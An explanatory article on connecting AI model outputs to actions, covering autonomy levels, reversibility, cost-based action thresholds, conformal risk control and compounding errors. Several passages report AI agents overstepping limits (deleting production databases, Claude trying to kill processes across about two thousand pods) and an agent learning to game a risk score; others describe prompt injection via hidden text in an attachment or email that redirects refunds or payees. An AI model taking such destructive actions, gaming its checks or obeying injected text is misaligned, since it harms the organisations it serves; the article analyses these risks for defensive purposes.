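# Connecting AI Predictions to Direct Action: How It Multiplies Both Benefits and Errors

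## What it means to connect a prediction to an action

An artificial intelligence (AI) model takes in data and produces an output, such as a fraud score for a card payment, a weather forecast or a passage of text. Many of these outputs are predictions in the broad sense that they estimate what is true, what will happen or what someone should do next, as when a language model proposes the next step in a task. A prediction changes little until a person or another program acts on it. Coupling means connecting a model's output to something that acts on it, with varying degrees of human involvement.

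Engineers worked on connecting predictions to actions long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for controlling undersea equipment remotely, according to the short history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a hospital could automate all of its analysis but leave every treatment to its staff.

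### One wrong output in four arrangements

Suppose a company wants to cut its storage bill and gives a language model a list of its databases. The model labels one of them a disposable test copy. In fact the company's shop writes live orders to it. (The case is invented, though agents have deleted real production databases.)

If the label only appears in a "purpose" column on an engineer's screen, the company has a wrong entry in a table. The engineer may correct it or never read that row.

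Based on the same mistake, the model might instead recommend deleting the database to save $100 a month. The engineer would still have to log in, find the database and type the command, and could notice the recent orders at any of those steps.

With human approval, meaning a person's consent to a particular action before it happens, the software prepares the deletion and waits for an engineer to click. The prompt may show the engineer little more than a name that suggests a copy. If the software instead deletes immediately, the first sign of trouble may be a customer who cannot check out.

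The four arrangements differ in how many chances someone has to notice the model's mistake before it does damage, although the model is equally wrong in all of them.

Published scales make similar distinctions. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a system at level A1 may analyse and recommend, one at A2 acts only after approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, and one at A3 acts alone within set bounds. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) use five tiers, ranging from only making suggestions to acting without approval at the time of the action. They assign tiers based on evidence, so if the logs show reviewers accepting everything by reflex, the deployment loses its human-approval tier even if its settings require approval. This seems right, because an approval step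 that never stops an action only delays it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's degree of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can run the same model in five modes: one plans without editing the source code, one asks for consent before most actions, one edits files freely, one has a second model review actions in the user's place, and one skips nearly all checks. Review by a second model became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and is now the built-in starting mode for most interactive sessions.

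### How a language model acts

A language model produces text, and it needs other software to do anything else. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and an input format. When a task requires a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured command that names the tool and fills in the inputs. Other software reads the command, runs it and returns the result as new text. The model then continues, perhaps with another call, until it produces a final answer. An agent is an AI system equipped with tools in this way, and it usually takes many actions in a row.

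Software always sits between a model's command and its execution, and whoever controls that software decides how closely the two are connected. The software can run the command, hold it for a person, pass it to another checker or refuse it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating a model's output from an agent's decision to adopt it, and both from the action itself. Their example is a government office where one agent reads complaints, another drafts replies and a third can issue refunds of up to 5,000 rupees. Hidden text in a scanned attachment instructs the reader to pay the refund. The text passes from agent to agent as part of the file, and the refund is about to go out although no person has decided to pay it.

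Refunds belong to one of the main channels through which agents act. Others run through code and data, communications, and physical or computing infrastructure. Hsu and colleagues grade actions in these channels largely by how easily someone could reverse them:

- In code and data, opening a proposal to change a program is reversible. Merging the change into the shared code is only partly so.
- A payment system can place a hold or block a card and lift it later, but the authors class a released wire transfer as irreversible.
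- Messages to customers are hard to take back, since a reader cannot unread them.
- Changes to access rights or live infrastructure are irreversible in their scheme and also amplify risk, because they can widen what later mistakes reach.

The infrastructure channel can let a model affect many machines at once. Anthropic reports that during one long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It also queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

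### What decides how much an output matters

First, authority is everything an agent's permissions and credentials allow it to do, whether or not the task needs it. Darapaneni and colleagues break it into rights to read data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions. The storage-saving agent needs to list databases and measure their size, but if it holds an administrator's password, it also has the authority to delete them. Hsu and colleagues treat the same product as a different risk depending on whether it has read-only access to a test environment or credentials for the live one.

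Authority is separate from the degree of coupling. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can do very little because its only tool is a calculator.

Speed and repetition affect how many errors occur before a person can respond. A card-fraud model approves or declines a payment within milliseconds, so nobody can review the case first. A system that wrongly labels one database in a hundred will make about one bad deletion in a hundred attempts and about a hundred in ten thousand. Errors may also occur together. Hsu and colleagues note that when many agents share a platform, one over-broad set of credentials appears in all of them at once.

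An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be about as bad as the harm itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own working context, which software can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which software can only partly roll back. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort those changes into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
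|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | A query that only reads rows |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | An edit to a private file with a saved copy |
| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | A change to access rights |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Content delivered to outsiders |

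In their account, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever is responsible for the action already has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Permission to use a tool does not establish any of these conditions.

An "undo" can also do damage. In a test on the database program SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table, let a new row arrive, and then reversed the creation by dropping the table. This returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the new row. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) lists database transactions with rollback among reversible actions, but a transaction can be rolled back only while it is open. In another SQLite test, the tool committed its update before returning, so there was no open transaction for a later rollback command to cancel. The company with the mislabelled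 database has a similar problem, because restoring last night's backup would lose today's orders.

Even people with time to study a tool find its class hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry labels 115 of 536 tools irreversible. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, only 75 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe. AI proposed most of these ratings and Sufi alone approved them, so they are weak evidence about which labels are correct, but they do suggest that a tool's name is a poor guide to its class.

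The remaining factor is the chance that someone notices an error while it can still be undone. People would notice a missing database within minutes, but they might not notice that one customer's old invoices were deleted until the next audit, after the backups that could have restored them have expired.

### A formula for expected harm

Darapaneni and colleagues put several of these factors into one expression, equation 1.3 of their book:

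Expected harm = P(failure) × Exposure × Action authority × Propagation

P(failure) is the probability that the system fails. Exposure is how much the company could lose in whatever the failure affects. Action authority is the set of changes the system can make without human involvement, and propagation is the number of further steps a failure passes through before someone catches it.

In an invented example, an agent has a 2% chance of failure, $50,000 at risk, authority over all of it (1.0) and four steps before discovery. The product is 0.02 × 50,000 × 1.0 × 4 = 4,000. If the agent can change only a tenth of the data without asking, and a check catches failures after one step, the product falls to 100. To get the same reduction from a better model alone, the failure rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.05%.

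The emphasis therefore falls on authority and propagation. An organisation sets both through credentials, approval rules and monitoring, and can adjust them quickly without changing the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise traces a system's effects to its capabilities, its permissions and the safeguards around it.

The book calls the equation "a conceptual model, not an empirically calibrated law". Nobody has agreed units for authority, and the book lists as open research questions whether anyone can measure propagation in deployed agents and whether narrower authority reduces harm in practice. Multiplying the terms can also give the wrong answer when one of them is zero. An agent that can only draft refunds changes nothing without a human, so its authority is zero and the equation gives zero expected harm, even though clerks do sign bad drafts.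 The equation has no separate term for reversibility. Its result is also an average, which hides the spread of outcomes, and according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) most agent failures are benign while some are catastrophic. The equation is therefore useful for finding what to change, but not for supplying a figure for a budget.

### Calibration and discrimination

Tight coupling leaves less room for human judgement, so more depends on how reliably the system's confidence indicates whether an action is good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of that confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the actions given 80% confidence succeed. Discrimination is how well confidence separates actions that succeed from those that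 fail.

A system can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two systems each propose 100 deletions, of which 80 are correct and 20 would destroy live data. System A attaches 80% confidence to every proposal. It is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the proposals are correct, but it has no discrimination, because it gives the harmful deletions the same confidence as the harmless ones. The company will therefore run either all 100 deletions or none, whatever minimum confidence it sets.

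System B gives each correct proposal a 60% chance of being right and each harmful one a 50% chance. Its calibration is poor, because the proposals at 60% always succeed and those at 50% always fail, but its discrimination is perfect. A manager who takes the numbers literally and requires at least 75% will block every proposal. A manager who has checked past results will set the threshold at 55%, run the 80 correct deletions and block the 20 harmful ones.

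B is the better system for a company deciding what to automate. The company can use past outcomes to correct B's probabilities, but no threshold will separate A's likely correct proposals from its likely wrong ones. Calibration still matters, because the action threshold (the probability of being right above which acting is worth more than not acting) is useful only if the stated probabilities match how often the system is right. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that calibration is a property of a population of predictions. A single deletion that goes wrong at 80% confidence therefore does not show that the 80% was mistaken.

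### The claim to test

Feng and colleagues write that autonomy can amplify both the benefits of AI and its negative consequences. The more precise claim, which needs testing, is that connecting a prediction to an action enlarges both good and bad effects, though not necessarily in equal proportion.

At the database company, gains and losses can grow by different proportions. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 deletions, 990 of them correct. Each correct one saves $100 and each wrong one costs $20,000. An engineer reviews them all for $5,000, approves every correct deletion and catches nine of the ten wrong ones. The company gains $94,000 after paying for the review and loses $20,000 from the wrong deletion the engineer missed. If it removes the engineer, the gain rises about 5% to $99,000, and the loss rises tenfold to $200,000.

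In card fraud, a correct warning that reaches a clerk the next morning does not stop the theft. If the system automatically declines the charge when it predicts fraud, a correct prediction saves the money, but a wrong one means an honest customer has to deal with a declined card and a phone call.

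## How sure a system must be before it acts

Whether it pays to act on a prediction depends on how likely the prediction is to be right and on what each outcome is worth. Suppose a right action gains B, a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing is worth zero. If p is the probability of being right, the average value of acting is

pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p exceeds L/(B + L), which is the action threshold.

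In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to pay refunds. Paying a correct refund at once gains the shop $5 in saved handling and goodwill, and paying someone who isn't entitled to a refund loses it $495. If the agent does nothing, the request joins the ordinary queue. The threshold for paying at once is therefore 495/500, or 99%. Over 50 refunds, an agent that is right 98% of the time would gain 49 × $5 = $245 and lose $495 on the one wrong refund, an average loss of $5 per refund.

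The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, which is 99 to 1 here. If the shop could usually recover mistaken payments, so that an error cost $45 on average, the threshold would drop to 90% with no change to the model.

### Adding a reviewer

The shop could also have a clerk check refunds before they go out. If a check costs c and catches a share h of the errors, the average value of acting after review is

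pB − (1 − p)(1 − h)L − c

If review costs $2 (c) and catches 80% of errors (h), it misses a fifth of them, so the expected loss from a wrong refund falls from $495 to $99. Acting after review is better than doing nothing when p exceeds (c + (1 − h)L)/(B + (1 − h)L), which is 101/104, or about 97.1%. Acting without review is better still when review costs more than the losses it prevents, which happens when p exceeds 1 − c/(hL) = 1 − 2/396, or about 99.5%.

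| Probability the refund is right | Value after review | Value of acting alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −$2.20 | −$20.00 | Do not act |
| 98% | +$0.92 | −$5.00 | Act after review |
| 99.2% | +$2.17 | +$1.00 | Act after review |
| 99.9% | +$2.90 | +$4.50 | Act alone |

When the agent's confidence is between 97.1% and 99%, refunds that would otherwise lose money are worth paying if the clerk checks them. Between 99% and 99.5%, the agent could act alone at a profit, but a check still saves more than the $2 it costs.

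The calculation assumes that clerks never reject a correct refund and that a blocked error costs nothing. If clerks wrongly rejected 10% of correct refunds, the range in which review is best would shrink to between 97.6% and 99.4%. A cost of $10 for each blocked error, say for dealing with an angry claimant, would only raise the lower limit to 97.3%. The calculation also uses the same h for every refund, although clerks may well miss more of the errors that look most plausible.

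The catch rate matters far more than either of these costs:

| Share of errors caught (h) | Do not act below | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40.0% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 89.9% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| 40% | 99.0% | 99.0% (review never pays) |

With a perfect reviewer, the shop could profitably run an agent that is wrong half the time. If the reviewer misses just one error in twenty, the agent has to be right about 90% of the time, because 5% of $495 is about five times the gain from a correct refund. If the reviewer catches less than about 40% of errors, the shop should drop the check and return to the single threshold of 99%. Where real reviewers fall in this table has to be measured.

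### The reject option and the price of a wrong answer

Engineers worked out the same rule for classifiers decades ago. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input, now called the reject option. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) explains that the system should answer when its expected loss on an input is below the loss from rejecting it, and abstain when it is above. For the refund agent, abstaining forgoes $5, and a wrong refund leaves the shop $500 worse off than a right one. The agent should abstain when (1 − p) × 500 is more than 5, which again means when p is below 99%.

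Some organisations cannot say how bad a rejection is compared with an error, for instance because errors injure patients while rejections take up staff time. They may instead set a target error rate for the cases the system accepts, or a minimum share of cases it must accept. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy is still to accept cases with an expected loss below a cutoff and reject those above it, choosing at random, if needed, for cases exactly at the cutoff.

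A target error rate is different from a cutoff for each action, though, because a limit on the average can allow individual actions that are not worth taking. Suppose the shop requires that at most 1% of paid refunds be wrong. If half its requests are 99.9% likely to be right and the other half 98.1%, the agent can pay them all and meet the target exactly. Each refund in the weaker half then loses $4.50 on average, which cancels the gains from the stronger half.

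*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the threshold to grading language model tests. It proposes including a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Putting B = 1 and L = t/(1 − t) into L/(B + L) gives t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), 9 at 90%, and 99 at the refund agent's 99%.

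Most tests have no such penalty. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right improves the expected score. Training a model to do well on these tests rewards it for answering at any confidence above zero, but the shop then connects it to a payment system that needs 99% confidence. The researchers think matching penalties to real harm is impractical in a general test, because the harm depends on the application and its users. It is easier for the shop, which has one application and can estimate its own losses.

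Models can be trained for such targets in two ways. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the model to state a confidence with each answer, and a separate rule withholds the answer if that confidence is below t. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 50% earns −0.25. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains the model to decide for itself whether to answer, given a target in the prompt. It reports that models trained with an earlier method of this kind did not learn to behave differently for different targets. A stated confidence seems better for actions because the shop can log it, compare it with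 outcomes and change the threshold without retraining the model.

### When the probability itself is wrong

These rules all assume that p is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study a model that either acts on its own prediction or passes the case to a person at a fixed labour cost. Their optimal threshold, 1 − (labour cost/error cost), matches the refund agent's upper limit when the reviewer catches every error. They also prove that a constant bias in the model's confidence raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the refund agent is overconfident by one percentage point, a limit of 99.5% lets it act alone at a true probability of 98.5%, where each refund loses $2.50 on average. If it is underconfident by one point, it never acts alone, because even a refund with a true probability of 100% gets a score of only 99%.

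When errors in p vary from case to case, a single cutoff may not be best. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The shop could check how often the agent had been right about damaged goods and about missing parcels, then set a separate threshold for each.

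DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested which thresholds language models follow. They gave eight models decisions that people had already made about hotel bookings, loans, Wikipedia comments and films, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two others. For those two, the line fitted to their choices stayed above half at every possible accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

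Telling the models the costs helped some of them. The researchers stated that an error cost four times as much as escalating, so the right threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose correctly 62.0% of the time without this information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length first. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes. After training on worked cost calculations, the Qwen model was almost perfect, but its score fell to about 84% when the prompt no longer stated the accuracy. It could do the arithmetic but lacked a reliable p. These models are small by current standards, and their exact scores matter less than this failure. Ordinary software can compare p with a threshold, so the shop's effort is better spent on estimating p.

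### Setting the threshold from past cases

Conformal risk control avoids the need for accurate probabilities by choosing the threshold from the system's record. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general procedure, which the shop could apply as follows:

1. Collect n past requests that the agent did not train on, each with the agent's confidence score and a verified answer on whether a refund was due.
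2. Count a loss of 1 whenever the agent would have paid a wrong refund, and 0 otherwise, including whenever it would have abstained.
3. For each possible threshold, add up the losses, add 1, and divide by n + 1.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which the result is no higher than the chosen risk budget.

With 999 past requests and a budget of 0.5%, the number of wrong refunds plus 1 must be no more than 5. The 1 accounts for the next request, which the method treats as an error. The shop therefore picks the lowest threshold that would have let through at most four wrong refunds.

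This guarantees that the expected loss on the next request is at most 0.5%, for any model and any score, however poorly calibrated, if three conditions are met. The new request must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could equally well have appeared anywhere among them. The loss must have a maximum, and a stricter threshold must never increase the loss on any case.

The budget applies to all requests, including those on which the agent abstains. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that operates a phone, and describes a 1% budget as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The paper's formula guarantees less than that. An agent that proposes 1,000 actions, carries out 100 and does harm with 10 has met a 1% budget, even though 10% of the actions it carried out were harmful.

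In CORA, one model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke. If the score is too high, a second model decides whether to ask the user, reconsider or abort. On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, higher than the 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without this protection. But CORA achieved the right outcome 80% of the time, compared with 44% for AutoGLM, and it intervened needlessly on 0.4% of steps in a matching set of harmless tasks. The risk budget sets only a maximum, so a system can stay within it and still be no less harmful than an unguarded one.

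An average error rate can also hide errors in the most important part of an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines tool calls that an attacker tries to alter through text the agent reads, such as an email that names a new bank account. Fields that set a recipient or account made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on errors across all fields could allow errors in about 8% of the recipient and account fields. In one test with a 10% overall limit, the total error rate was 2.9%, yet the system accepted every recipient or account field that had been attacked.

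Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% error limit for recipients and accounts, this kept errors between 0% and 0.3% across six models, but the agents' measured usefulness was only 9% to 15%. Even that result relied on a score computed using the attacker's text, which would not be available in a real deployment.

Rare actions pose a further problem because, with the added 1, n past cases cannot support a budget below 1/(n + 1), even if the system made no errors in them. A 0.5% budget needs at least 199 cases, and a budget of one in a million needs 999,999. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of fields containing credentials in any calibration set, so they could not certify a 1% budget for those fields and had to pool them with others.

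### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check based on competing theories of the world, each of which gives its own probability that an action will cause harm. The system starts with a weight for each theory, called its prior, and updates the weights as data arrive. It blocks an action if any theory that remains plausible gives a probability of harm above a set limit.

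Suppose the refund agent has three theories about a new batch of claims:

| Theory | Current weight | Chance that a refund is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 90% | 0.2% |
| Customers claiming twice by mistake | 8% | 3% |
| Organised fraud | 2% | 40% |

The weighted average chance of a wrong refund is about 1.2%, so an agent that used the average would pay under a limit of 5%. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories by weight and keep a theory only if its weight is at least a chosen share of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. With a share of 5%, the fraud theory drops out, the bound is 3% and the agent pays. Lowering the share to 1% keeps the fraud theory in and raises the bound to 40%, so the agent does not pay.

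The researchers prove that if the chosen share is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability stays at or below the bound at every step. Unlike conformal risk control, this result does not need exchangeable data. But the condition is strict. With 1,024 theories of equal prior weight and δ = 5%, the share must be below about 0.005%, so the system must still consider even very unlikely theories.

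They tested the check in a simulated game with that many theories. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an "explosion" if a reward went above a fixed level, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. When the share was close to zero, the check blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. When it was close to one, the check rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. In between, the check did about as well as the ordinary weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the bound in practice, though the average has no comparable guarantee.

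Even a check that used the true harm probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per turn. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Where the guarantees break

Data shift is the most common threat to conformal risk control. For example, last year's refunds may not resemble this year's requests. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for losses of at most 1, the guaranteed limit rises by the sum of the statistical distances between each past case and the new one. With 999 past cases, a distance of 0.001 for each adds 0.999 to the limit. The guarantee then permits an error almost every time, although actual errors may remain rare.

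The shop can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common, if it knows how much more common they are and if each kind is as likely to be valid as before. A new type of fraud breaks the second condition. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) states that after such a drift no method can certify the same risk without some assumption linking old data to new. In one of its tests, the measured risk after the shift was 0.3%, but its method typically added a safety margin of 67.5 percentage points for drift, which shows how weak the link can be. A theory-based bound can cope with change only if one of its theories already describes the change.

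Dependent steps cause trouble even when the data do not shift. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, its later checks may all pass because they use the wrong record. Opoku and Banahene therefore treat a whole run, from request to final answer, as one case. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. In a simulation with a risk target of 8%, a threshold based only on the final answer allowed a risk of 10.4% after conditions worsened. In a test built from a public question-answering dataset, it allowed 31.7%. Their method kept the risk below 1% in both, but it intervened in more than two-thirds of runs. Counting by run also reduces the evidence, since 1,000 runs of 20 steps supply 1,000 cases, not 20,000.

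Setting any threshold also requires knowing the loss. If a wrong refund might cost anything from $95 to $4,995, the refund agent's threshold without review is between 95% and 99.9%. A cap on refunds gives the loss a maximum, which conformal risk control requires. The loss from a leaked customer file has no obvious maximum, and as L grows without limit, L/(B + L) approaches 100%, so no realistic p justifies acting without review. The method of Bengio and colleagues treats harm as a yes-or-no event, so it needs no maximum loss, but someone must define harm and decide what probability of it to accept.

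Sometimes more caution increases the loss. An agent that stops after closing a customer's old account but before opening the new one may do more damage than one that finishes the job. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that in such cases the standard procedure can exceed its limit on loss by almost any amount up to the maximum loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides a guarantee for procedures whose chosen setting is stable, which roughly means that adding one case changes the result little.

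Conformal risk control remains valid when every refund has the same confidence score, but under a strict risk limit it will allow no refunds. A score can also measure the wrong thing. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) describes a controller that chose among 729 ways to set up an agent's instructions and tools. The controller's average confidence was 0.14%, while the agent succeeded about 60% of the time. The controller had spread its probability almost evenly over the 729 options, so its confidence reflected the number of options and had almost nothing to do with the agent's success. A rule that sent cases below 50% confidence to a person would have sent all of them.

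Finally, a score that predicted success in past cases may stop predicting it once an agent learns how to get a good score. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not found loopholes in the risk estimator. If the shop rewarded its agent for refunds that passed the check, the agent could learn to describe claims in ways that receive low risk scores, whether or not the claims were valid.

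## How errors grow, and how they get corrected, once predictions drive actions

A threshold treats each action separately and takes its probability of being right as given. But an agent usually picks its action from several candidates, the people it deals with respond, and one action leads to the next. All three affect how many errors occur and how much harm they do, even if the model stays the same.

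### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose the online shop's agent can switch the shop to any of ten delivery companies. Each would save $1,000 over the contract, but switching costs $1,200, so the shop should not switch. The agent's estimates of the savings are right on average, but they contain random errors with a standard deviation of $300. If the agent picks the company with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose savings it has overestimated. With ten equally good options and normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.54 standard deviations on average, or $462. The agent therefore predicts an average gain of $262 from a switch that would lose the shop $200.

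*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The ten estimates are unbiased before the agent chooses, so the overestimate comes entirely from choosing the highest. It grows with the number of options, from 0.85 standard deviations for three to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A manager who picks the top-ranked option in a report makes the same mistake, but software can compare thousands of options and act on the top one immediately. Similarly, if an agent drafts many versions of an action and submits the one with the lowest risk score, that score will tend to be too low.

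When the options really differ, the highest estimate is still a good guide to which one to choose. Suppose the true savings also vary around $1,000, with a standard deviation of $300. The highest estimate then averages $1,653, and the true saving for that option averages $1,326, well above the $1,000 average for a random pick. The overestimate falls from $462 to $326. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced faulty simulation results from the original paper but found the same pattern, with less disappointment as the true values move further apart.

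To correct this, Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards the typical value for such options, and moves it further when the estimates are noisier. In the second example, errors and true differences are equally large, so the agent should halve each estimate's distance from $1,000. That turns $1,653 into the correct $1,326. In the first example, the companies are equally good, so the agent should move every estimate to $1,000, and it would then leave the contract as it is. But the shop has to know roughly how much delivery companies really differ, and it can learn this only by recording how past choices turned out.

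### When the other side knows more

The shop also buys used phones. Suppose each phone is worth $100 to its owner, and the agent's estimates are $20 too high half the time and $20 too low the other half. The estimates are right on average if the shop only publishes them, but if it turns them into binding offers, owners who know what their phones are worth accept $120 and refuse $80, so the shop overpays by $20 on every phone it buys.

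Economists call this adverse selection. If refurbishing makes each phone worth $115 to the shop, the shop loses $5 on each phone it buys, even though its average offer is $100. It could offer $10 less than each estimate and make $5 on each phone it still buys. Zillow took on this kind of risk when it went from publishing estimates of home values to buying homes.

The optimizer's curse also affects people who only read predictions. Adverse selection depends much more on connecting predictions to actions, because a phone's owner cannot profit from a wrong estimate until the shop commits to paying it.

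People can also search for a model's mistakes. If the refund agent wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent claims and a fraudster can submit 100 different ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Other claimants can then copy the one that worked, so the 1% error rate measured on past claims no longer applies to new ones.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps, and any mistake ruins the result. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independent of the others, the agent's chance of success is about 37% (0.99^100).

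| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Small gains in the reliability of each step therefore matter a great deal in long tasks. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing, from 69 to 138.

A run can also do damage before it fails. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. A refund agent that looks up the wrong order may go on to pay the wrong customer, close the wrong claim and email one customer's address to another.

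Repeating a task doesn't by itself make errors compound. If the agent pays 1,000 separate refunds and gets ten wrong, the other 990 are still right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times.

### Mistakes shared by many copies

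Separate actions can fail together if the same model takes all of them. Suppose 100 shops use the same refund agent, and each has a 1% chance of a costly failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one shop fails per day, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. If every copy fails in the same circumstances, all 100 shops fail together about once in 100 days. The average is still one failure a day, but an insurer that covers all the shops needs far larger reserves.

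Most real cases lie somewhere in between. With n copies, a failure probability of p and a correlation of ρ between any two copies, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

For the 100 shops, this is about 1.0 with no correlation, 3.3 with a correlation of 0.1, and 9.9 with perfect correlation. Even a modest correlation therefore removes much of the benefit of spreading the risk.

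Shared errors also make a second copy of the model a weaker reviewer. If half of the refund agent's mistakes are ones that every copy makes, the reviewer can catch at most the other half. Even with review, the agent would then have to be at least 98.8% sure before acting.

METR's results suggest that many of a model's failures recur on the same tasks when it is run repeatedly. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Retrying helps on the tasks with mixed results, but not on those the agent always fails.

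### Predictions that change their own data

Actions can also change the data a company uses to train its next model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this mathematically, with a data distribution that depends on the model in use.

For example, the shop may inspect claims from a city more closely when its model predicts more fraud there, and closer inspection finds more fraud. Suppose the recorded fraud rate is 1% plus half of the predicted rate. A first prediction of 6% then produces a recorded rate of 4%. If the shop retrains its model on that figure, the next recorded rate is 3%, then 2.5%, and it eventually settles at 2%. If each predicted percentage point instead added 1.2 recorded points, a first prediction of 6% would produce recorded rates of 8.2%, 10.8% and 14.0%. The rate would keep rising until inspectors had found all the fraud.

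Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data change little enough in response to the model, under conditions on how the model's errors are measured. In this example, the recorded fraud rate must change by less than one percentage point for each point of change in the prediction. But the model can converge on a wrong prediction. At 2%, the prediction matches the shop's records exactly, but those records include only the fraud that the shop caught through inspections. Checking the model's calibration against them would therefore reveal no problem.

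Acting on predictions can also make a good model look bad. If a factory services a machine because a model predicted a breakdown, the machine keeps running and the factory may record the warning as a false alarm. Similarly, a shop that blocks a payment may never learn whether the customer was honest. It could let a small random share of flagged payments through to see how many are legitimate, but this would allow some fraud.

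### Finding and repairing mistakes

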